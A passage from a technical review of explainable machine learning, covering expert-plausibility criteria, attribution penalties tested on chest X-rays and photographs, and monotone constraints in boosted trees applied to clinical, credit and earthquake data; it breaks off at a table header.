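The results of such a search depend on which good models it samples. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that a sampler should accept any starting model and loss function and return a small set of good models with diverse attributions. This diversity makes experts more likely to find a model that fits their beliefs, whether those beliefs are sound or mistaken.

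### Who supplies the expectation

In the bearing study, the expectation is a formula that anyone can check and that was fixed long before the networks existed. Few fields have expectations this precise. In Li and Barnard's nanoparticle study, the expectations belong to five typical stakeholders and differ in kind as well as content. An experimental scientist expects the features she can control in the laboratory to affect the particles' physical properties. A manufacturer says, "I believe focusing on experimental features will save me money."

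The scientist's expectation is a claim about nature, and a model that agrees with it may be more likely to be right. The manufacturer wants a model that relies on cheap, controllable features. Such a model may well be more useful to a factory, but its agreement with the manufacturer's wish is no evidence that those features matter. A selector can tell the two kinds of statement apart by asking what observation would change the stakeholder's mind. If none would, the statement is a practical requirement, like cost or speed, and should not count towards plausibility.

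Language models increasingly draft the rankings and criteria used to judge plausibility. EXAGREE uses one to turn a stakeholder's description into a ranking. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) used another to search the literature for criteria that experts apply in seven tasks, such as predicting sepsis or classifying supernovae. One criterion for sepsis is that patients over 65 are at greater risk. Ten specialists could then delete, add or rewrite criteria, and they left about 90% of them unchanged. The drafts may have been good, or the specialists may have accepted criteria they would not have written themselves. Asking a few experts to write their own criteria before seeing the draft would help to tell which.

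T-FIX, a broad benchmark, scores how well the explanations that language models write for their own answers agree with experts. These explanations may not reflect what the models relied on. Havaldar and colleagues compared six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found no consistent association between accuracy and agreement with experts, although the benchmark was large enough to detect a moderate one. An expert-sounding explanation therefore can't replace an accuracy test when choosing a model. The study did not examine whether such explanations help to predict accuracy on unfamiliar data.

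### When experts disagree

The simplest way to handle disagreement among annotators is to remove it from the data. Resck and colleagues kept only the labels and marked words on which a majority of HateXplain's annotators agreed, and discarded posts without a consensus. This gives a clean target, but plausibility then measures agreement with the majority on the easier posts. HateXplain had instead averaged the markings, so that a word marked by two of three annotators counts as two-thirds relevant. Averaging preserves the disagreement, but the result can be a compromise that no annotator holds.

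Other researchers give each expert a separate target. The criteria in T-FIX can be replaced, so a hospital can score explanations by its own doctors' priorities. EXAGREE treats each stakeholder separately and can return a different model for each. This works for scientists who want to explore a dataset in several ways, but a bank that must make one decision about each loan applicant still has to choose one model.

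Suppose a second expert joins the invented example and gives A a plausibility of 0.80 and B a plausibility of 0.50, compared with the first expert's 0.40 and 0.70. Under the one-standard-error rule, the first expert chooses B and the second chooses A. Both models have an average score of 0.60. A selector who wants to avoid a model that either expert finds absurd could choose B, because its lowest score is 0.50 and A's is 0.40. Another selector might give the second expert more weight because her earlier predictions were better, and choose A.

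If each expert's score is treated as a separate goal, adding experts can only add models to the frontier. Apart from exact ties, a model that no other model dominates on two goals stays undominated when a third is added. With enough experts who disagree, nearly every candidate will be on the frontier, which leaves the choice of model unsettled.

When people disagree about which model is more plausible, it helps to find out why. Two engineers who disagree about which frequency reveals a cracked ring can damage a bearing and measure it. Other disagreements are about what the model is for, as with the pneumonia model that suited insurers but not doctors. A plausibility score can't settle those, and the two sides may need different models.

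## Penalising attributions outside the region experts mark

If every candidate model relies on a shortcut such as the copyright tag, ranking the candidates by plausibility won't help. An attribution penalty uses the expert's knowledge during training, by adding a term to the loss that grows when the model relies on features the expert has marked as irrelevant. Researchers can also use penalties to test the criterion more directly, by raising a model's plausibility and checking whether its accuracy under distribution shift rises too.

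### The gradient penalty

Many later studies start from the penalty that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed. The expert supplies a mask $A$, with $A_{nd} = 1$ if feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$ and 0 otherwise. If $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the training loss is

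$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, and the last keeps the model's parameters $\theta_i$ small. The middle term, the attribution penalty, measures how strongly the log probabilities respond to a tiny change in each marked feature. Unmarked features add nothing to it, so the model can use or ignore them. Ross and colleagues decided against requiring large gradients on relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be, and far from the decision boundary they should often be small.

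The weight $\lambda_1$ determines how much accuracy training gives up to avoid the marked features. In the clinic example, where two instruments give readings with a correlation of 0.99, suppose the expert marks the second instrument. For a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with squared error, the gradient for the second reading is simply $w_2$. Training then minimises the error plus $\lambda w_2^2$, and the best value is

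$$w_2 = \frac{0.0199}{0.0199 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the result is about $1.97x_1 + 0.02x_2$, whose error of 1.02 is barely above the minimum of 1.00. The penalty raises the error only slightly here because the first reading can replace the second. It raises the error much more if the marked feature is a suppressor variable. In the interference example, marking the second sensor with $\lambda = 1$ turns the perfect model $x_1 - x_2$ into $\tfrac{2}{3}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}x_2$, which has an error of 0.22.

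Ross and colleagues advise against choosing $\lambda_1$ by validation accuracy when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. They recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equally large.

The researchers tested the method on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square indicates the digit, but in the test images it is random. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training images and 55% of the test images. When the mask covered the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, which the same network reaches on ordinary digits. This is an ideal case, because the researchers knew exactly where the shortcut was.

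Even without a mask, the same penalty can produce candidate models for an expert to choose from. Ross and colleagues trained one network, marked the features with its largest gradients as irrelevant, trained a second network with that mask, and repeated the process. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already recovered normal accuracy, but the last networks began to use the decoy squares again.

Penalising a gradient requires second derivatives, which slows training. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a related penalty slightly more than doubled the time per batch.

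### Small gradients on features the model uses

A gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change, so it can be close to zero for a feature that decides the prediction. Suppose a two-class model computes the score $z = 8s$, where $s$ is 1 if a grey square is present and 0 if it isn't, and converts the score into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. When the square is present, the probability is 0.9997 and its gradient with respect to $s$ is only 0.003, even though removing the square would lower the probability to 0.5.

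Ross and colleagues reduce this problem by using log probabilities. For two classes, the expression inside their penalty equals $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of the score, which is about −8 in this example. But when the model gives both classes equal probability, $1-2p$ is zero, so the penalty is zero however strongly the score depends on the marked feature.

Log probabilities don't help if the model's score changes in a step as $s$ increases. If the score stays at 0 until $s$ reaches 0.4, climbs to 8 by 0.6 and then stays there, the gradient is exactly zero at $s = 0$ and $s = 1$. The penalty is therefore zero if the data contain only those two values.

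The penalty also does little to suppress effects spread over many pixels. Suppose a score depends on 10,000 marked pixels, each with a weight of 0.001. Brightening them all by one unit raises the score by 10, the same as brightening one pixel with a weight of 10. Yet the sum of squared gradients is 0.01 in the first case and 100 in the second. This matters for X-rays, because images from two hospitals may differ slightly everywhere.

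*Right for Better Reasons* makes the general objection that input gradients only approximate a model's decision boundary. A more direct check is to change the marked features by a realistic amount and see whether the prediction changes, as researchers did with the copyright tag. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) recommends including such changes in training.

### Chest X-rays with a reversed correlation

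Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether penalties of this kind improve accuracy under distribution shift, and whether attributions become more plausible at the same time. They created three tasks in which a shortcut works on the training images and misleads on the test images:

- **Synthetic task.** The network has to tell images with one cross from images with two. A small box sits in the bottom left corner when there is one cross and in the bottom right corner when there are two. In the test images the positions are swapped.
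- **Hospital task.** The network has to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In training, 90% of the ill patients come from PadChest. In testing, 90% come from NIH. The mask is a circle that leaves out the edges of the image, because earlier networks had relied on patients' shoulders.
- **View task.** The network has to detect pneumonia in X-rays taken from the front or from the back. In training, 90% of the ill patients have one view, and in testing 90% have the other. The mask consists of boxes that experts drew around the pneumonia.

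Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training with five alternatives. Two are Ross and colleagues' penalty and GradMask, which takes the difference between the two class scores and penalises its gradient outside the mask. The other three use a copy of each image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. ActDiff penalises the distance between the network's internal representations of the copy and the original. Adversarial training uses a second network, trained to distinguish the two representations, and trains the first network to make them indistinguishable. Masked training trains the network on the shuffled copies and tests it on normal images.

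Their plausibility score was intersection over union (IoU). Let $B$ be the marked region, and let $A$ contain the same number of pixels, chosen for having the highest attributions. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Because the regions are the same size, an IoU of $u$ means that $2u/(1+u)$ of the top pixels lie inside the marked region. An IoU of 0.5 corresponds to two-thirds of the top pixels, and 0.05 to about a tenth. High scores are easier to reach with large masks. If the mask covers half the image, random attributions score about 0.33, so scores for the large circle and the small pneumonia boxes are not comparable.

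### Plausibility and accuracy on the X-rays

On the synthetic task, the ordinary network relied on the box and ranked every test image the wrong way round. All five alternatives reduced this reliance, though the two gradient penalties trained unstably and never fully solved the task. Across all training runs, networks with a higher IoU tended to do better on the test images. Masked training was an exception, because its networks learned to count crosses but their attributions still highlighted the box.

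The X-ray results were different. The table gives averages over ten training runs for the tasks with the reversed correlation. AUC is the probability that a network ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so guessing would score 0.50. Each IoU cell lists the score for input gradients first and the score for integrated gradients second.

| Training method | Hospital AUC | Hospital IoU | View AUC | View IoU |
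|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 / 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 / 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.11 / 0.05 |

On the hospital task, GradMask and ActDiff improved both AUC and IoU, but masked training had the highest AUC with no consistent gain in IoU. The gains in AUC are small compared with the variation between runs. GradMask's gain of 0.04 is about two standard errors, and ActDiff's gain of 0.03 is less than two.

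On the view task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its IoU on integrated gradients fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had the best input-gradient IoU, 0.17, but its AUC was no better than guessing. Someone choosing among the six methods by input-gradient IoU would have picked ActDiff on the hospital task and GradMask on the view task. Both choices beat ordinary training, but three other methods did better than GradMask on the view task.

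Viviano and colleagues also ran both tasks without the induced correlation. Ordinary training then reached 0.93 on the hospital task and 0.76 on the view task, and no method did meaningfully better. GradMask reached 0.94 and 0.75, while ActDiff fell to 0.63 and 0.60.

They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be in a particular part of the image. In the synthetic task, the shortcut is a box outside the mask, so a network that stops using that area also stops using the shortcut. But a change of camera view alters the appearance of the lungs, and a network can use that difference while its attributions stay on the lungs. Attributions can also look bad when the network has learned something useful. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter that it learned from the marked region may respond to similar patterns elsewhere.

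The paper is cautious about the result. Its samples were small (5,542 training images for the hospital task and 2,696 for the view task), the shifts were unusually strong, and the methods can't remove confounders inside the mask. It calls for tests in other settings before anyone concludes that plausibility and generalisation are unrelated.

According to the appendix, their automatic search set the weight of Ross and colleagues' penalty to 0.0001, the smallest value allowed, on both X-ray tasks with the reversed correlation. This probably came close to switching the penalty off, so its poor results are weak evidence against it.

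The other concerns ActDiff's large gain on the view task. When Viviano and colleagues repeated the search with a wider range, the selected penalty weight was below one trillionth, and the AUC was still 0.71. They suspect that even tiny weights have a strong effect when the masks are small. I think the learning rate is a more likely cause, since it was almost 600 times lower than in ordinary training. If so, the gain had little to do with the mask, and there was no reason to expect IoU to rise with it.

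### Real moves between hospitals

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria avoid the artificial shift and the small samples. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer without a penalty on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per model. Their plausibility score, which they call enrichment, is the share of attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers.

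The researchers tested whether enrichment separates correct findings from false alarms. For the convolutional network, the probability that a correct finding had higher enrichment than a false one was 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at the second American site and 0.618 in Hanoi. The model's confidence separated them better at every site. The researchers also fitted a detector at the training hospital that combined confidence with enrichment, and it treated high enrichment as a weak sign of error. In Hanoi, correct findings tended to have higher enrichment, so adding enrichment made the detector worse.

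This supports Viviano and colleagues' doubts with far more data, taken from real hospitals, but Chapagai and colleagues compared predictions by one model, whereas model selection requires comparing different models. Their region is also so broad that a network that relies on the wrong part of the lung still scores well, and most false alarms probably come from evidence somewhere in the chest. The reversal may be partly due to the mix of diseases at each hospital, since enrichment was close to uninformative within single diseases.

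### Penalising the regions that carry a prediction

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, report a more encouraging result with a penalty that doesn't use gradients as attributions. They divide an image into 50 regions and search for a small set that supports the prediction. If $x_S$ is the image with only the regions in $S$ visible and $x_{\bar S}$ is the image with those regions removed, the score of the set for the correct class $y$ is

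$$F(S) = p(y \mid x_S) + 1 - p(y \mid x_{\bar S})$$

If a patch of grass alone gives "dog" a probability of 0.3, and removing the patch from the photograph lowers the photograph's probability of "dog" to 0.6, the patch scores 0.3 + (1 − 0.6) = 0.7. At each step, the search adds the region that raises the score most.

The method uses this ranking to compute two penalties. If the top region lies outside the expert's mask, the deviation loss adds that region's score to the training loss. For each later region outside the mask, the redundancy loss adds the amount by which that region raised the score. The penalties apply only at every tenth training step and to images that the model classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.75.

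Removing a whole region can reveal reliance that a gradient misses, such as when a model's output changes in a step in response to a grey square. However, removal also creates images unlike any in the data, which is also a problem with marginal Shapley values.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two collections of photographs with outlined objects. They measured plausibility with the Point Game, which checks whether the attributed region overlaps the object. Each cell in the middle columns below gives the percentage after ordinary fine-tuning, then with the penalty. The last column gives the accuracy of the better of two controls that use the same masks but no attribution penalty. One blanks out backgrounds at random, and the other pastes objects onto backgrounds from other photographs.

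| Data and model | Accuracy | Point Game | Better control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 / 65.4 | 45.7 / 47.3 | 64.8 |
| Saliency-Bench, vision transformer | 53.8 / 58.1 | 49.3 / 50.3 | 58.8 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2 / 55.9 | 45.3 / 56.0 | 56.3 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 / 79.8 | 76.3 / 82.3 | 80.6 |
| ImageNet-S, vision transformer | 79.1 / 79.4 | 87.0 / 87.7 | 76.9 |
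| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3 / 73.1 | 86.3 / 88.3 | 70.8 |

Accuracy and plausibility rose in all six comparisons, although some gains in the Point Game were smaller than the variation between the three training runs. Attributions from methods not used in training also improved in five of six comparisons. This eases the worry that led Resck and colleagues to keep the explainer out of their training loss.

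The controls show that much of the gain in accuracy comes from the masks rather than the penalty. On Saliency-Bench, pasting objects onto new backgrounds gave an average accuracy of 59.8% over the three models, the same as the penalty. The penalty has a clearer advantage on ImageNet-S, where it averaged 77.5%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 75.9% for the better control.

Plausibility and accuracy also diverged under other penalties in the same study. XIL, an older method that suppresses activation outside the mask, raised the vision transformer's Point Game score on ImageNet-S from 87.0% to 91.0% but lowered its accuracy from 79.1% to 70.1%. Anyone selecting on plausibility alone would have chosen the XIL model over Chen and colleagues' own.

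They also trained an AI agent that reads a phone's screen and taps a button, with the button's outline as the mask. The share of successful taps rose from 84.6% to 89.2%. The reported percentages all correspond to a test of 65 tasks, so the gain is three extra successes in a single training run. Rewarding the agent for successful taps, with no attribution penalty, raised the success rate to 87.7% but lowered the Point Game score from 81.5% to 76.9%.

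### Other penalty studies

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, return to chest X-rays, with 14 kinds of abnormality and a separate mask for each. Their penalty uses a Grad-CAM heat map for each abnormality, and equals the share of the strong heat that falls outside the boxes radiologists drew for it:

$$\ell = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}}$$

Here $G$ is the heat map with weak values removed, and $M$ is 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere. In four networks, the share of all heat inside the boxes rose from 5–14% to 40–63%. The F1 score changed far less, rising by 0.002, 0.016 and 0.037 in three networks and falling by 0.014 in the fourth. Faruqui and Dubey trained each network once and measured plausibility with the same Grad-CAM maps they had penalised, so they don't treat the improvement as proof of faithfulness. They also didn't test on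 another hospital's images.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an even more extreme case, in which training rewarded only the match between attributions and masks. The attributions came to closely resemble the masks but accuracy dropped severely, so a network can learn to highlight an object without learning to recognise it.

Some studies report gains under distribution shift. In *From Attribution to Action* (2025), a network trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another reached 96.63% accuracy, compared with 91.92% for the best competing method. The network's masks came from a component that learned during training which regions matter, so the result is stronger evidence for attribution penalties than for using expert-marked regions.

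In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) trained a system using words that annotators had highlighted in texts. They report improvements in plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy, including on data from outside the training distribution. The system selects the most important words and predicts from them, and it is trained for all three goals together, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from matching the annotators' highlights.

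Attributions can also match human judgment without helping a model distinguish similar classes. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) discusses a classifier that sorts requests to a digital assistant. "Alarm" is a sensible word to rely on when identifying a request to set an alarm, but it appears just as naturally in a request to check one. Training a model to focus on such words can make it confuse the two. The paper instead uses a large language model to identify words that distinguish similar classes, and reports better accuracy and robustness.

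### Why the results differ

The choice of attribution method explains only part of the disagreement. Viviano and colleagues tried input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures how the output changes. Plausibility was weakly related to accuracy with all three. Occlusion resembles the method in *Where Not to Learn*. On the view task, it also gave ActDiff a lower IoU than ordinary training (0.04 versus 0.08).

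The plausibility scores differ more. IoU requires the strongest attributions to fill the marked region, while the Point Game only requires an overlap. A network that recognises pneumonia from one small patch inside a large box would pass the Point Game but get a low IoU. Some of the X-ray networks with a low IoU may therefore have relied on reasonable evidence. But this can't explain why GradMask, which had the best IoU, performed no better than guessing.

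The tasks differ in where the misleading information is. A photograph's background is separate from the object, so an outline of the object excludes most of it, but hospital and camera view affect the whole X-ray. Masks may also provide information unrelated to shortcuts. Saliency-Bench photographs often contain several objects, and a mask shows which one the label refers to. This would help explain why the accuracy gains were larger there than on ImageNet-S, and why the controls did equally well.

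The biggest difference between the two studies is distribution shift. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test images, and they state that their results do not establish robustness to shift. Their only test on changed images used random noise and a single training run. CLIP's accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points with the penalty and 0.8 without it, but was still higher with the penalty. ResNet-101 lost much less accuracy with the penalty than without it. *Where Not to Learn* thus gives evidence that masks can improve ordinary accuracy, which is compatible with Viviano and colleagues' evidence that a more plausible network may still fail when a correlation reverses. Running the newer penalty on the hospital and view tasks would show whether a better attribution method changes Viviano and colleagues' result.

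### Setting the weight without shifted data

Using penalties to prepare for an unknown shift also has a practical problem. Viviano and colleagues chose the penalty weights using validation images that had the reversed correlation, like the test images. Someone who has such images could select a model on accuracy alone.

To see what happens otherwise, they repeated the experiment with validation images that shared the training correlation, and set every penalty weight to 1.

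| Training method | Hospital, validation AUC | Hospital, test AUC | View, validation AUC | View, test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Masked | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| ActDiff | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GradMask | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.37 |

On the hospital task, GradMask scored about the same as ordinary training on the validation images but ten points higher on the test images. A selector could benefit from a mask in a tie like this. Masked training did even better on the test images, but its validation score would exclude it from the set of good models unless the margin were at least 0.05. On the view task, every method failed, and GradMask had the same scores as ordinary training on both sets of images.

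Viviano and colleagues recommend validating on data from a different environment, and note that this doesn't require knowing the exact source of the shift. A few hundred labelled X-rays from another hospital may therefore be more useful than masks for thousands of training images.

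## Constraining the model instead of its attributions

An attribution penalty discourages a model from relying on certain features, but someone has to choose its weight, and some of the reliance may remain. Experts who know the direction of a feature's effect can instead impose it with a monotone constraint. This requires that the prediction never fall, or never rise, as the feature increases and everything else stays the same. An increasing constraint on feature $j$ means that

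$$f(x_1,\dots,x_j,\dots,x_n) \le f(x_1,\dots,x_j',\dots,x_n) \quad \text{whenever } x_j \le x_j'$$

The condition covers every possible input, including combinations that never occur in the data. It also applies to the model's predictions, so it doesn't require choosing an attribution method.

A constraint can remove a real pattern along with the noise. *Monotonic Constraints*, a page in the documentation of the boosting library XGBoost, simulates an outcome that depends on $5x_1 + \sin(10\pi x_1)$, a rising trend with a wave on top. The constrained model fits the trend but not the wave. Because the wave is part of the true function, this model will predict worse than an unconstrained one if there is enough data to learn the wave. With real data, the expert has to judge whether a dip in the curve is a real pattern or noise.

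### How boosted trees enforce a constraint

A boosted model is a sum of trees, so it is increasing in a feature if every tree is. A library can therefore enforce the constraint one tree at a time. When the algorithm considers a split on a constrained feature, it rejects the split unless the side with the higher values also gets the higher output. Splits further down could still reverse that order, so the algorithm also limits the outputs allowed within each branch.

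How a library sets these limits affects accuracy. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) gives an example in which a split on the constrained feature predicts 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. At the time, the LightGBM library capped every prediction on the left at the midpoint, 0.45. Suppose the right side splits again on a second feature, into 0.5 and 0.8, and some points on the left whose second feature falls in the range of the 0.8 branch have a true value of 0.7. The constraint allows a prediction of 0.7 for these points, because it compares only inputs with the same value of the second feature, but the midpoint rule limits them to 0.45. Auguste and colleagues propose a faster method that allows 0.5 and a slower one that allows 0.7 by tracking separate limits for different parts of a branch.

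Part of the accuracy lost under a constraint can therefore be due to the algorithm rather than the expert's knowledge. The XGBoost documentation warns of a similar effect in the histogram method, which considers only a limited number of split points. A constraint may rule out all of them and leave the trees unnecessarily shallow. Requiring every tree to be monotone is also stricter than necessary. If one tree adds 0.5 when a feature passes a threshold and another subtracts 0.1 at the same point, the sum still rises. These effects may be small, though. On census data, the best method that Auguste and colleagues tried reduced the loss by at most 1% early in training and by about 0.1% later.

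### What a constraint guarantees about attributions

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, discuss a property called demand monotonicity. If a model never falls as a feature increases, then raising that feature for one case should never lower its attribution. Marginal Shapley values have this property. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, gives a short proof for the version that takes the missing values from one fixed baseline case. Raising feature 1 by $c$ changes each bracket in the Shapley formula by

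$$f(x_1 + c,\ \text{rest}) - f(x_1,\ \text{rest}) \ge 0$$

where the rest is the same in both terms. The attribution is a weighted average of the brackets, so it can't fall. Averaging over many baseline cases, which gives the marginal values, preserves the result.

Conditional Shapley values don't have the property. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model $f = 100x + y$ and three equally likely cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional attribution of $y$ is 16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1), so it falls when $y$ rises. This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, which makes it a sign of a high prediction. Someone who checked expected signs with conditional values could reject a model that obeys the expert's rule everywhere.

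Integrated gradients can mislead in a milder way, by giving a feature an attribution that has the right sign but shrinks when it should grow. For $f = x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and $x_2 = 1$, Chen's formula gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0.25 when $x_1 = 1$ and 0.19 when $x_1 = 3$, although the model's output is higher at $x_1 = 3$.

### Predicting survival after prostate cancer

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested the drawbacks of such constraints in medicine in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They used records of 85,432 American men who had surgery or radiation therapy for prostate cancer. Their XGBoost models used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of the patients were.

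The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival if the others stayed the same. They took the features on which a majority agreed and discussed them with their main clinical collaborator. This left nine features for which an increase should only ever lower survival: age, other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood, and two Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look.

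An unconstrained model trained on 68,345 patients did not meet these expectations. The researchers set a feature to each of its values in turn for all test patients and averaged the predicted survival. The curves for tumour stage, PSA and the secondary Gleason pattern went up and down, both where patients were plentiful and where they were few, so a shortage of data in some ranges can't be the whole explanation. The constrained model's curves only fell, and both models had an AUC of 0.77.

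Vallon and colleagues then drew 300 training samples at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, and trained both kinds of model on each sample. The constrained models did better with 100 or 200 patients, but the two learning curves overlapped at larger sizes. The expert knowledge evidently compensated for a shortage of data in the smallest samples and otherwise made no difference to accuracy on patients from the same database.

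It did make a difference to the explanations. The researchers measured the SHAP distance between two models $A$ and $B$ over $q$ test patients as

$$d_{\text{SHAP}} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_j \big|S^A_{ij} - S^B_{ij}\big|$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ for patient $i$, and the sum includes each model's base value. The distance was largest in the smallest samples, then fell and levelled off well above zero. Vallon and colleagues think that this plateau probably shows the true difference between the two kinds of model. Some of it may be ordinary variation from training, since they did not compare it with the distance between two unconstrained models.

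On these data, a hospital could use a model that behaves as its doctors expect without lowering the AUC. This is a good reason to choose the constrained model, which will never predict better survival for a patient merely because his tumour is at a later stage. We don't know whether it would also be more accurate at other hospitals or in later years, because the researchers tested both models only on patients from the same period and database.

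### Reversing the constraints

If any set of constraints could have been imposed without hurting performance, the result would be weak evidence about the clinicians' knowledge. To check this, Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine constraints, so that older age or a later stage could only raise predicted survival. The reversed models did significantly worse than the unconstrained ones at every training size.

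Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, ran the same check on five public datasets about loan default and bankruptcy. The table shows XGBoost's loss in AUC as a percentage of the unconstrained model's AUC.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | Loss, expected direction | Loss, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
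| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 4% |
| German loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |

The performance losses on the German loans are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On average, the constraints reduced performance by 0.9% when imposed in the expected direction and by 8.6% when imposed in the wrong one.

The Polish companies are the exception. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for a dataset of that size. But reversing them made the loss only 1.6 times as large, which suggests to me that many of the directions were doubtful. The features are financial ratios, many of which share a numerator or denominator, so it is hard to say what should happen when one rises and the others stay the same. AUC also understates the damage here. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive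 to how well a model finds the 4.7% of companies that failed, dropped by 14.8%.

Reversing a constraint is an easy way to catch an expert's mistake, but it depends on the data being reliable. On the pneumonia records, this test would probably have made a constraint that asthma must raise the risk of death look wrong when it was right.

### Clinicians choosing between the two models

Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model from its explanations. Six prostate cancer specialists each compared the two models on 36 patients. For each patient, they saw two SHAP bar plots side by side, each showing one model's five most important features, and chose the plot that depicted the better prediction. They had watched a ten-minute video and answered test questions about reading the plots, but did not know how the models differed.

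They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. They were also no more confident when they chose it, with an average confidence of 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.65 when they chose the other model.

The study's main text instead emphasises that clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two models' SHAP values for a patient were further apart. In a logistic regression, each unit of SHAP distance multiplied the odds of choosing the constrained model by about 1.34 (coefficient 0.29, p = 0.031), so a 45% chance of choosing it would become 52%. Vallon and colleagues take this as first evidence that clinicians' preferences could be used to train such models, much as people's preferences are used to train chatbots.

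I find the evidence weak because the regression accounted for differences between pairs of models but not between clinicians, and 36 answers from one person are not independent. Even if the share of answers favoring the constrained model does rise with the distance between the models, it averages 47.7%, so clinicians must have slightly preferred the unconstrained model, or had no preference, for patients on whom the models were similar.

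The test should also have been easier than an ordinary choice, because the researchers used pairs of models from the quarter with the largest SHAP distances and picked half of the patients from those on whom the two models differed most. But they trained these models on only 400 patients, so the constrained ones may have had odd attributions too, especially for the 14 unconstrained features.

A more basic problem is that a plot for one patient can't show the fault the constraint corrects. Suppose an unconstrained model gives tumour stage T2c an attribution of −0.30 and the later stage T3a an attribution of −0.20. A clinician looking at the T3a patient sees that a late stage lowers survival, as expected. The mistake appears only when the clinician compares the two patients. Lay people could pick out the better newsgroup classifier because the word "Posting" was visibly irrelevant, but here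 both models used sensible features and differed in how the features' effects changed from one value to the next.

The result gives serious reason to doubt that models should be chosen by asking experts which explanation looks better. Clinicians had stated the relevant knowledge clearly enough for a program to enforce it, but clinicians' judgements, made one patient at a time, did not favour the model that followed it. Plotting predicted survival against each feature would have shown the difference between the models directly.

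### Earthquakes and ground that moves sideways

Lateral spreading happens when an earthquake makes loose, wet soil behave like a liquid and slide towards a river or another open edge. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) trained models to predict lateral spreading from the 2011 earthquake at 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand. The ground spread at 42% of the sites. The models used four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open edge, slope, and peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of shaking as a fraction of gravity ($g$).

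Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. Kumar trained 33 variants and checked whether each followed this rule on 120 sampled site profiles. Three of the five model types below are explainable boosting machines (EBMs), the same kind of readable model used in the pneumonia study.

| Model type | Variants | Accuracy | Profiles that obey the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
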